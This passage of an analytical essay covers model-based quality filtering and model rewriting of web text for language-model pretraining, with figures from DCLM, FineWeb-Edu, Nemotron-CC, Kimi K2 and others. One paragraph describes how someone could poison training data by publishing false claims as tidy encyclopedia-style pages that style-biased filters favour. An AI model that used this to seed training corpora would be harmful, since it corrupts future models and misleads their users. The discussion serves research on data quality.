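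AskLLM is the filter that comes closest to having a knowledgeable reader go through the whole crawl. DCLM tested it by asking a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each page was well structured, informative and free of harmful content. It took far more compute than fastText and performed worse, which suggests that the pages such a reader would rate highly are not necessarily the best ones for training.

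They also compared the filters with people. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged about 500 documents as good or bad training material, with three judgements per document. The instructions included a recipe for noodles with shiitake mushrooms as an example of a good page and the dial-in details of a prayer line as an example of a bad one. Pairs of judges agreed about 71 percent of the time. AskLLM matched their judgements best. Given one page they liked and one they disliked, it ranked the page they liked higher about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for both the best and the worst of the fastText filters. The models trained on AskLLM's selection were still worse. The organisers suspect that human curators would choose too narrow a range of text.

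*DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu came out in the same month, and which corpus looks better depends on the test and the scoring software. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes models trained on 350 billion tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another set of school-type questions, and DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. A mixture of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the school-type questions. The DCLM organisers found the two corpora about equal on MMLU when the scoring program compared the probabilities of whole answers, but DCLM led by close to 10 points when a different program compared those of single letters.

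### Educational value or Wikipedia style

If a classifier measures educational value, rewriting a page's content in another style should not change its score much. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests this. The researchers had a large model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on both versions of each page.

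The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With two similar classifiers built for Nemotron-CC, it rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. About 6 percent of the pages (7 percent according to the paper's abstract) went from 2 or lower to at least 3 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, enough to enter the corpus. The filter normally keeps about 9 percent of FineWeb's text, so restyling the whole crawl might increase the amount kept by more than half. In a separate sample of 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, scores rose in every area.

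Some of this increase is justified by the prompt's criteria. The criteria for lower scores list disorganised presentation and incoherent writing as faults, and a rewriter that organises a muddled page makes it easier to learn from. The rewriter may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz concede that their numbers are approximate. They did not train a model on the newly admitted pages, so the experiment does not show that such pages do harm.

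Their check on the annotator is harder to dismiss. Three master's students each graded the same 100 documents with FineWeb-Edu's own prompt, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. That is a large difference on a six-grade scale with a cut-off at 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on typical pages. The result still suggests that the small classifier learned part of its tendency to overrate polished text from the large model's grades. The classifier's embedding model also handles only 512 tokens at a time, so it cannot take account of the whole argument on a long page.

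Outsiders can also exploit a filter that is known to favor one style. Someone who wanted false claims in the next model's training data could publish them as tidy encyclopedia entries. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raise this possibility, and it would take little effort, since any chat model can do the rewriting.

DCLM's filter has a different bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages to which a classifier of the same design had given odd scores, and suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. The paper promotes a competing method based on word frequencies, so failures in the classifier help its case. But the training examples make this failure likely. News articles are common among the random web pages used as bad examples and rare among instructions for chat assistants, so a classifier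 that uses only words will associate the language of news with low quality.

### Removing bad pages

The usual explanation of these filters is that they find web pages resembling a small set of excellent text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper that first circulated as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, argue that this explanation is wrong. They studied filters of DCLM's type, which learn to separate a reference set from the crawl. If such a classifier works perfectly, the score of a page *x* is

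score(*x*) = P_ref(*x*) / (P_ref(*x*) + P_crawl(*x*))

where the two terms are the page's probability in the reference set and in the crawl. The ranking thus depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 2 percent of the reference set and 1 percent of the crawl. The ratio is 2 and the score 0.67. Another kind makes up 1 percent of the reference set and only 0.1 percent of the crawl, so the ratio is 10 and the score 0.91. The second kind ranks higher although it is half as common in the reference set. Being unlike the rest of the web counts as much as being like the good examples.

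Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a large web corpus. They repeated this with several reference sets, including DCLM's combination and OpenOrca, a set of three million instructions with GPT-written answers. With most of the sets, stricter filtering kept raising scores on ARC's easier questions. The models' predictions of the reference text itself improved up to a point and then got worse, although they should have kept improving if the filter worked by imitation. With OpenOrca, the models trained on the strictest selections predicted OpenOrca's text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

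They then tried a method that does imitate the reference set, sampling web pages to match its topics. Models trained this way predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on the benchmark. In another experiment, they used OpenOrca to select a fifth of the corpus, then used that fifth as the reference set for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the fifth itself reached 50.1 percent accuracy, while one trained on the second, much stricter selection reached 53.8, so resembling the reference set did not make text the best to train on.

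DCLM's filter uses GPT-4's answers, together with the forum's, to decide which pages to discard. The pages it keeps can differ a good deal from both, so the filter doesn't steadily turn the web into an imitation of a chat assistant. GPT-4 still influences what the new model trains on, but one can't predict the resulting corpus from GPT-4's writing.

Nait Saada and colleagues also doubt that the score measures quality in general. They reason that a model trained on better text should do well even at predicting worse text. When they made bad text by scrambling the tokens of some documents, models trained on corpora with fewer scrambled documents generally did better even on corpora with more of them. But models trained on pages with high filter scores had no consistent advantage on low-scoring pages. The researchers conclude that the filters mainly bring the training text closer to the benchmarks.

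That conclusion means that benchmark gains overstate how much a filter improves a model's general ability, as FineWeb-Edu's results on Reddit and Twitter already suggested. The models behind the conclusion were small, though, and a developer who wants good answers to school and general-knowledge questions may be content with it.

### The same standard in other languages

Many developers have copied the two open recipes, sometimes for languages they weren't designed for. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) compares them on Chinese web text and prefers FineWeb-Edu's method, mainly because of its results on Chinese-language tests. The evidence from English tests is weak. The two methods scored 23.5 and 21.1 percent on the harder ARC questions, where guessing would get about 25. They scored 38.8 and 37.8 percent on the easier ones and tied on MMLU.

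*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* reports a similar preference when filtering Arabic text. The team graded 100,000 Arabic pages, less than a quarter of the number used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The classifier they trained on these pages reproduced the grades almost as well as FineWeb-Edu's did, with an average F1 of 0.48. This educational classifier kept 136.9 billion words, while a fastText filter kept 170.6 billion. The team then trained billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from each filtered corpus, and the educational classifier's corpus gave the higher average over ten benchmarks.

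A written description of good text may be easier to move between languages than a collection of English examples, which would help to explain both results. The same view of what counts as educational is then applied in the new language. The Tahakom team used FineWeb-Edu's prompt, once in English and once in Arabic translation, rather than writing new criteria for what makes an Arabic page worth reading. Their Arabic corpus therefore started from a standard that an American-French company wrote for English web pages and that Meta's model interpreted. Any skew against dialect or entertainment could carry over too, though the English measurements do not show how large it would be in Arabic.

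### Changing the examples, or the teacher

Newer pipelines mostly keep a classifier that takes little compute to run, but change where its training examples come from. *GneissWeb* (2025) runs DCLM's classifier alongside a second one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model graded as educational. Two filters with different biases are less likely to throw out the same good page, but both of these base much of their standard for quality on language models.

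*MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of models for phones and other small devices, proposes that text which improves a model during training should also make good examples for a classifier. For better evidence that the examples were good, the models' developers tested candidates by their effect on a model. They then trained a fastText filter on the successful ones and repeated the process. The candidates included pages that a language model had scored above 4, DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and forum answers, textbook material written by a model, and real teaching materials.

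Meta had used a test of this kind for small specialised datasets. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and finished its training on 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset. They used the resulting scores to judge whether the dataset was worth including. This test takes more compute than asking a model to rate a page. It also works only for whole datasets, so it can't replace a classifier, though it can guide one.

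Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, built a filter for web documents that combine text and images. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet real images and had it write accompanying text at four levels of quality, ranging from captions unrelated to the image, through captions with a single subtle error, to accurate and detailed ones. The prompt specified the quality level, so nobody had to grade the results. They used 80,000 of these examples to train a classifier small enough to score 130 samples a second. Models trained on the captions it selected averaged 31.3 on five tests of questions about images, compared with 30.4 for the best competing filter. They used Claude's text only to train the filter and did not add it to the corpus.

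Some filters take their standard of quality from the evaluation tests. In 2025 David Mizrahi and colleagues introduced BETR, which trains a small model to predict how close a page is to the evaluation tasks, according to Nait Saada and colleagues. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) adapts the idea by using the highest-scoring part of its own corpus as good examples, and compares this with DCLM's combination. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best results on ARC's easier questions when they used those same questions as the reference set.

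Model-taught filters seem to favor, indirectly, pages that resemble tests, and selecting pages by their similarity to tests makes that preference explicit. It also makes the test scores less informative, because choosing pages that resemble a benchmark partly determines how the model will do on it. The standard now comes from exam questions, most of which people wrote, so no chat model has to judge quality, but a trained classifier still decides which pages the next model will learn from.

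## Nemotron, Kimi K2 and Trinity Large: web text rewritten by models

Strict filters leave less distinct text than the size of the filtered corpora suggests. About 80 percent of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline consists of near-copies, according to Su and colleagues, who built the Nemotron-CC corpus at the chip company Nvidia. Without the copies, FineWeb-Edu shrinks to about 0.2 trillion tokens. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens from it would mean repeating each passage about 75 times. Developers can avoid some of this repetition by having an existing model rephrase the good pages.

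### Restating a page instead of repeating it

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model restate pages from C4, an older and rather noisy web corpus. They called the method WRAP, for Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, and tried four styles: language for toddlers, Wikipedia-style English, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. The instruction for the Wikipedia style was a one-sentence request for a paraphrase of the paragraph. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the rewriter tended to lose information from longer ones. They kept the original pages as half of the training text so that the new model would learn to cope with typos and bad grammar.

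They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. On eight tests of general understanding, a model trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4 percent and one trained on all of it averaged 47.3, so doubling the human text did not help. A model trained on half of C4 plus rewrites of the same pages averaged 49.4. Its lead over the model trained on half of C4 alone shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4 without TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

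Maini and colleagues say that rewriting made training about three times faster, but for a model this small, that figure can't include all the compute used for rewriting. By the rules of thumb given earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes 85 billion tokens and generates as many uses about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly as much as training the new model takes. The method saves compute only when the developer uses the rewritten text to train a larger model or several models.

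One reason a model learns more from a restated page than from the same page again is that memorising the wording helps it less. On a second pass over the railway engineer's page, the words come in the same order, so the new model can predict them better simply by memorising the sentence. Further repetition adds little after about four passes, according to work by Niklas Muennighoff and others that Su and colleagues cite. If a rewritten version contains the question of how much an 18-metre rail lengthens on a hot day, the model has to produce "six millimetres" after quite different words. Memorising the engineer's sentence doesn't help much with that, but learning how heat, steel and length are related helps with both versions. Maini and colleagues offer two other explanations: the rewrites are cleaner than ordinary web text, and their style is closer to the questions in the tests.

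The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition directly for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports an experiment on an early version of the model. The team trained it on text from a wiki in three ways and measured how many of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions it then answered correctly:

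| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 each | 28.94 |

Variety accounts for the smaller part of this gain, although the usual argument for rephrasing emphasises it. Replacing the original with a single rewrite, repeated just as often, added 3.63 points, and using ten different rewrites added another 1.55. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the second gain amounts to about 67 more correct answers, which might partly be luck. The first gain is too large to be explained by luck. The rewrite may have stated the facts more plainly than the original, or the rewriting model may have added facts it learned in its own training.

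Moonshot tried to prevent the latter by checking the meaning of each rewritten passage against its source. Its pipeline splits a long document into pieces, rewrites them in order with the earlier context in view, and joins the results. Moonshot used prompts that call for different styles and perspectives. For mathematics, the rewriter turned documents into something like a student's study notes, and the team also translated good material from other languages into English. The team rewrote each of its other large collections at most twice, fewer times than in the experiment. It still lists factual errors and unintended toxicity among the method's unsolved problems.

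Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, simulated a severe shortage of text by giving each model only a tenth of the human-written tokens recommended for its size under a standard rule. A model with 2 billion parameters, for example, got 4 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. One group of models repeated this text until they stopped improving. A second group also trained on rewrites made with a method called SynPro. A third group trained on as many tokens as the second, all of them new human text. The scores are averages over nine tests.

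| Parameters | Repetition | SynPro rewrites | New human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

Yu and Xiong estimate that the rewrites made the scarce text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition did. More surprisingly, the two larger models did better with rewrites than with ten or more times as much human text. This probably has to do with the tests. SynPro rewards its generator for text that becomes easier to predict after the new model has trained on FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, and such text is likely to resemble test questions. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of an ordinary description, new human text gave better results at every size, so rewriting didn't replace the variety of a larger web crawl.

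### How small the rewriter can be

A small model is usually enough for rewriting, because the facts come from the original page. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports that rewriters from different model families produce about equally useful text, and that models that are better in general aren't reliably better at rewriting. Developers can therefore use almost any competent small model, though they need experiments to find the best one.

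Some teams use large models anyway. *RePro* (2025), an earlier paper by Yu and Xiong, compares several methods, including ReWire and ProX. In ReWire, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reasons step by step about a page before rewriting it. In ProX, a Llama model of the same size only writes small editing programs for a sample of passages. A 0.3-billion-parameter model then learns to write such programs and edits the rest of the corpus. ProX saves compute in the same way as a quality classifier, because the large model processes only a sample. It also leaves most of the human wording in place.

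Rewriters can also be too small. Yu and Xiong asked OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, to turn pages into question-and-answer exercises, comparisons and similar forms. Before any special training, only 34.8 percent of its outputs were faithful to the source. In 57 percent, the answer was wrong or had no support in the page, and in the rest the question was off topic. Yu and Xiong then trained the rewriter with reinforcement learning that rewarded good prose, usefulness to the new model and faithfulness, and the share of faithful outputs rose to 96.1 percent.

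The same judge that assigned the rewards also measured the improvement, so the rewriter may have learned to score well with that judge. A separate check counted how many names from the source, such as those of people and places, reappeared in the output. The share of outputs that kept more than 80 percent of them rose from 62 to 76 percent, a real but more modest improvement.

The 400-million-parameter model still averaged 48.5 with the untrained rewriter's text, compared with 46.8 for repetition, even though about two thirds of the reformatted passages misrepresented or missed their source. The result was similar for phi-1, whose textbooks were full of errors. Higher benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that a rewriter copied its facts correctly.

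### How Nemotron-CC sorts the crawl

Nvidia applied rephrasing to a whole web crawl. Its Nemotron-CC dataset contains 4.4 trillion tokens of human text from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl and 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Nvidia used models to choose which pages to rewrite and how.

Su and colleagues began with three quality classifiers. They built two of them with FineWeb-Edu's method and the same 460,000 sample pages, but had Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B grade the pages for one and Nvidia's own Nemotron-4 340B for the other. The third was DCLM's word classifier, unchanged. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier for licence reasons, because it was trained on Llama 3's grades.

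Each classifier ranks all the documents and divides them into 20 buckets of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers. If the two educational classifiers put the engineer's page in buckets 13 and 15, and DCLM's classifier puts it in bucket 19 because it opens with a question, the page scores 19.

This rule makes sense because the classifiers seldom agree on the best pages. In one snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers agreed on only 10 percent of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality. Only FineWeb-Edu's chose another 35 percent, and only DCLM's chose the other 54 percent. The combined score rated 25 percent of the text as high quality, compared with between 8 and 14 percent for any single classifier. Models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average.

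The 20 buckets still reflect only the classifiers' opinions, so Su and colleagues tested each bucket on a model. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with 34 percent of the new text from the bucket in question. Bucket 19 was clearly the best, and buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed. On the basis of these results, they grouped the buckets into five levels:

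| Quality level | Buckets | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 |

They also stopped applying hand-written rules to the best pages. Such rules had removed 18 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Exempting those pages raised a model's MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5. More openly than most developers, they describe their overall aim as a move from fixed rules to a "learned flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then write and select better data.

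### Five ways to rewrite a page

Su and colleagues wanted to remove noise and errors from the low-quality pages without losing useful content, so they had the rewriter turn them into Wikipedia-style prose with the prompt from *Rephrasing the Web*. The high-quality pages were already well written. To get more text out of the same facts, the researchers ran each of these pages through all five prompts. They didn't rewrite the levels in between because they lacked the time and computing power.

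| Source | Prompt | What it asks for | Synthetic tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pages | Wikipedia style | A paraphrase in encyclopedic English | 336.3 |
| High-quality pages | Wikipedia style | The same | 372.9 |
| High-quality pages | Diverse QA pairs | Up to eight questions with answers | 499.5 |
| High-quality pages | Distill | A condensed but complete version | 157.6 |
| High-quality pages | Extract knowledge | Only the useful facts, in textbook prose | 303.6 |
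| High-quality pages | Knowledge list | The facts as an organised list | 203.2 |

The rewriter was Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model that Mistral developed together with Nvidia.

To produce questions and answers, software first cuts the engineer's page into segments of whole lines, each short enough to fit into 1,000 tokens together with the instructions. The rewriter tended to oversimplify longer segments, which is also why Maini and colleagues stopped at 300 tokens. The model then receives a prompt to write questions that require different kinds of thinking, and to answer them in clear, concise language. The prompt lists the forms the questions may take, such as yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, comparisons and problems to solve, and includes an instruction to concentrate on facts and concrete details.

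For the engineer's page, the model might write questions about why old railway lines had gaps, whether an 18-metre rail grows by six millimetres or six centimetres when it warms by 30 degrees, and how much a rail twice as long would grow. It would probably not write one about the stationmaster. The page contains the answers to the first two questions, but the model has to work out the third answer itself, and nothing in the pipeline checks the result.

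Software then removes formatting marks and very short outputs, shuffles the questions, and chooses how many to keep based on the segment's length. It adds these to the end of the engineer's original segment to form the finished training document.

This makes the total for synthetic text hard to interpret. The quizzes come to 499.5 billion tokens, slightly more than the 451.3 billion tokens of pages they were based on. The size of that figure suggests that it includes the attached segments. If it does, people wrote most of those tokens, and perhaps a quarter of the 1.9 trillion tokens labeled synthetic in Nemotron-CC.

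The other prompts produce text that replaces the page. "Distill" tells the model to keep technical terms, examples and reasoning, and to add no new claims. "Extract knowledge" lists the subjects worth keeping, including science, law, history and business, and tells the model to disregard anything without useful facts. The rewriting model therefore judges which parts of a page matter, after the classifiers have judged the page as a whole. The anecdotes would be removed at this stage, even though the page containing them had passed the classifiers.

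By the earlier rule of thumb, reading and writing all this text took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 15 percent of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia published the corpus, so other developers can use these rewrites instead of generating their own.

### What the rewriting added

Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about as many tokens. When Nvidia tested both models, its own scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3. Their averages over ten tests, including MMLU, were much closer, at 64.7 and 64.2. On the other nine tests, the two models had nearly the same average, and Llama was ahead on six.

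The two models differed in much more than synthetic text, so this comparison doesn't show what the rewriting contributed. To measure this, Su and colleagues trained two pairs of models on a trillion tokens each. In the first pair, replacing the low-quality pages with rewrites raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriter may have introduced false information. In the second pair, one model was trained on the high-quality pages eight times, and the other was trained on them four times, with rewrites replacing the other four passes. The model trained with rewrites averaged 56.7, compared with 55.8 for the other, and their MMLU scores were almost the same.

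These gains are useful but small, and they suggest that better selection of human-written pages helped Nvidia's model more than the rewriting did. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the rewrites for accuracy or for faithfulness to the originals. They also did not remove test questions from the corpus, although they point out that the corpora and the model they used for comparison had the same problem.

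### Which choices matter

DatologyAI more systematically compared ways of producing synthetic text. In most of its experiments, it trained a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Usually, half of these tokens came from good web pages, and it varied the other half. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

| Second half of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5 |
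| Other human web text | 46.2 |
| A model's continuations of web text | 46.2 |
| Simple summaries of web pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia's model-written textbooks | 47.1 |
| Rewrites of low-quality pages | 48.6 |
| Rewrites of the same good pages | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own method | 50.4 |

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries from an instruction of three short sentences. The result was nearly as good as Cosmopedia, for which a much larger model wrote textbooks from scratch. So much of the benefit of such textbooks may come from packing more information into each token, which a small model can do by summarizing an existing page.

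Continuations, in which a model is given part of a document and continues it in the same style, worked only as well as more human text and did not fill any gap in the web data. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* acknowledges that even this result may overstate their value, since the generator had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added knowledge from that training.

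The quality of the source page matters too. Rewrites of good pages that the model had already seen did slightly better, by 0.6 points, than rewrites of bad pages it had not seen, even though the bad pages contained new information. Both kinds beat the baseline by at least 3 points. By Nemotron 3, Nvidia had stopped training on the lowest two quality levels of its crawl and was looking for more good pages to rewrite.

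Format also matters. DatologyAI used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 10,000 web documents and found that fewer than 2.7 percent were conversational, though people mostly use language models in conversation. When the researchers raised the share of natural conversations in the training data, scores rose slightly and then levelled off. A developer who turned every page into a dialogue would therefore gain less than one who mixed several formats. DatologyAI also found that variety mattered more as training runs grew towards a trillion tokens.

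BeyondWeb's lead is harder to assess. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter models, it averaged 63.7, compared with 61.1 for the synthetic text from Nemotron-CC's good pages and 58.4 for WRAP's question format. BeyondWeb started from pages that the company had selected with its own methods, so the test measures its selection as well as its rewriting. The company does not publish the full recipe. It also concludes that naive methods bring little and that good results take "rigorous science and practical expertise", but it sells such expertise and so has an interest in that conclusion. In the table, simple rewrites achieved three quarters of BeyondWeb's gain over repetition.

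### Rewriting by the trillion

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model released that December and trained on 25 trillion tokens. To rewrite its web data, Nvidia replaced Mistral NeMo with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Nvidia had previously rewritten only the high-quality level. Now it also applied five prompts from Nemotron-CC to the medium-high level of 110 snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. At the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, writing them took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 3 percent of the compute used to train the new model. Reading the source pages would have added a comparable amount.

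The Qwen model also translated web pages from nine languages, including Chinese, French and Russian, into English. Nemotron-CC's classifiers then selected the best translations, and the Qwen model rewrote the top ones with four of the prompts. Nemotron 3 Nano had already started training on this data when Nvidia noticed that some high-scoring translated pages were uninformative, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. For the public version of the data, a language model filtered the translations again, removing about 10.6 percent of the tokens, and scores in an internal test rose slightly.

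Nvidia doesn't explain why the classifiers made this mistake, but the translator's style may be the reason. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured higher scores for restyled pages, and turning a careless advertisement into correct, smooth English could have the same effect. Nvidia found the mistake only because somebody looked at the pages.

Some of Nemotron 3 Nano's other data goes beyond rephrasing. For a set of science exercises, a large Qwen3 model read a passage from a technical web page and wrote a graduate-level question inspired by it. The question had to be answerable without the passage. The model then answered it without seeing the passage. Nvidia trained on 4.3 million of these exercises, about 32 billion tokens. The passage supplied only the subject, and the reasoning and the answer came from the model, much as in phi-4's exercises.

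Nvidia could check its rewritten code more strictly. Another Qwen3 model rewrote all of the company's Python files, and software tested each result for syntax errors and compared its quality with the original. The Qwen3 model also translated the files into C++, and training on these translations made the new model better at writing C++.

The largest documented case is Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. DatologyAI prepared all of its pretraining data. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, about 1 trillion were text in other languages, and about 800 billion were code. DatologyAI rewrote the web pages using methods that build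 on BeyondWeb.

Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a prepared mixture of 20 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the synthetic share. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into the mixture, the share was about 40 percent, and Trinity Large trained on about 7 trillion tokens of model-written text. That would be more than all the text in Nemotron-CC, both human and synthetic. The share would be smaller than in phi-4, but phi-4 repeated its synthetic text many times. DatologyAI had enough different rewrites that Trinity Large would not have needed to repeat any.

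The description of the data does not name the models that did the rewriting. If they had 3 billion parameters, the size at which results levelled off in DatologyAI's own experiments, and each rewrite was about as long as its source, they would have used about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 8 percent of the compute for the main training run. With 8 billion parameters, they would have used about 20 percent. The share is higher than for a model like the largest Llama 3 because Trinity Large uses so few of its parameters at a time that training takes little compute relative to the amount of text.

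Sirovatka and colleagues present the results as evidence that synthetic text works at this scale. The finished model shows that a developer can train on trillions of rewritten tokens without an obvious failure. But the team didn't train a version without the synthetic text, so nobody can tell how much it helped.

### Rewriters from other companies

Meta used Llama 2, an earlier model in the same series, to select text for Llama 3. Developers who use a model to rephrase web text for pretraining often use one made by another developer.

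| Method, corpus or model | Built by | Models that graded or checked text | Models that wrote or rewrote text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | Carnegie Mellon University and Apple | None | Mistral 7B (Mistral) |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral), Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Mistral NeMo (Mistral and Nvidia) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | The classifiers from Nemotron-CC | Qwen3 models (Alibaba), Phi-4 (Microsoft), DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) |
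| SynPro | Carnegie Mellon University | Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) |

The table lists only the main models. For Nemotron 3 Nano's data, Phi-4 cleaned up 428 billion tokens of web pages about programming, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

Nvidia has capable models of its own and used one as an annotator. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for most of the rewriting, probably because the model is small, fast and free to download. Competitors can therefore improve each other's models without any agreement. Alibaba doesn't need to know that an American company is using its model to rewrite web pages, and it has no say in what the next model learns from them.

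The chain extends further back than the table shows. GPT-4o was Phi-4's teacher, so OpenAI indirectly helped prepare Nemotron 3 Nano's programming pages. It also indirectly helped prepare Nemotron-CC through DCLM's classifier, which reportedly learned in part from GPT-4's answers. According to DatologyAI, Alibaba reported using rephrased text for Qwen 2.5, the generation before Qwen3. Nvidia can list the models it used, but no one can trace all the earlier models that prepared the text those models were trained on.

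Any rule about AI systems that improve AI systems therefore has to cover more than what a developer does with its own models. A company that had never trained a language model could download a small one, rewrite a trillion tokens with it, and train its first model on the result.

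## GPT-5, Claude and Gemini: what closed developers disclose

Nvidia, Microsoft and Arcee AI have described their data in enough detail for outsiders to check some of the arithmetic. The developers of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok don't publish their pretraining data or a full account of how they made it. The evidence about these models consists of remarks by staff, a sentence or two in each system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model and its risks), and disclosures that European and Californian law now require.

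### o3 as a teacher for GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. About half an hour in, a speaker said the company had used its o3, an earlier model that works through a problem at length before it answers, to "craft a high-quality synthetic curriculum" for teaching GPT-5 complex topics in a way the raw web never could. He added that this foreshadowed "a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each generation of models does more to prepare the data for the next. The transcript *LIVE* (2025) identifies him only as Sebastian. A second transcript, Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, has the same remarks almost word for word.

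At the GPT-5 launch, Sébastien Bubeck said the breakthrough lay in producing the right kind of data, designed to teach, rather than more data. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists him as a presenter. He had earlier co-written the phi-1.5 paper at Microsoft, and the same argument was behind the phi models.

He probably meant that the curriculum was for pretraining, at least in part, since he compared it with the raw web, but he did not say so outright. He also said that OpenAI had "cracked pre-training, then reasoning" and that the two were now interacting more deeply, which would be consistent with a reasoning model writing pretraining text. But he introduced the method as one of several experimental techniques, and a curriculum of exercises could also be used in post-training.

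Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview with Matthew Berman dated the same day, *Mark Chen* (2025), that Bubeck led the company's synthetic data programme and that OpenAI had used some of the results in GPT-5. When Berman asked how OpenAI divides its computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Chen mentioned synthetic data as one of the things happening "on the pre-training side". Together, the two accounts are good evidence that o3 wrote training text for GPT-5, and fair evidence that OpenAI used such text in pretraining.

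These statements are poor evidence of how much synthetic text there was or how much it helped. Chen said OpenAI wanted to keep the exact mix private, though the synthetic part was growing. Berman raised the common objection that a model trained on its predecessor's text can be only marginally better than the predecessor. Chen replied that synthetic data could be of higher quality and could do more than broaden a model's surface knowledge, and that OpenAI had seen "enough signs of life" to use it. Neither he nor Bubeck gave a score for a version of GPT-5 trained without the curriculum.

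Chen could not name an area where synthetic data had fallen short, although he thought some areas suited it better than others. But in Microsoft's published experiments, models trained without ordinary web pages did markedly worse on obscure facts. OpenAI may have solved that problem, or it may have kept enough web text in the mixture to avoid it.

### One sentence in a system card

Anthropic's descriptions of its training data have become more explicit. In the 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic listed "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among its sources. People could have written such data, although Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* interprets the phrase as meaning synthetic data. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one 2026 model, Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models". It uses the same words for Claude Opus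 4.7 on its Transparency Hub.

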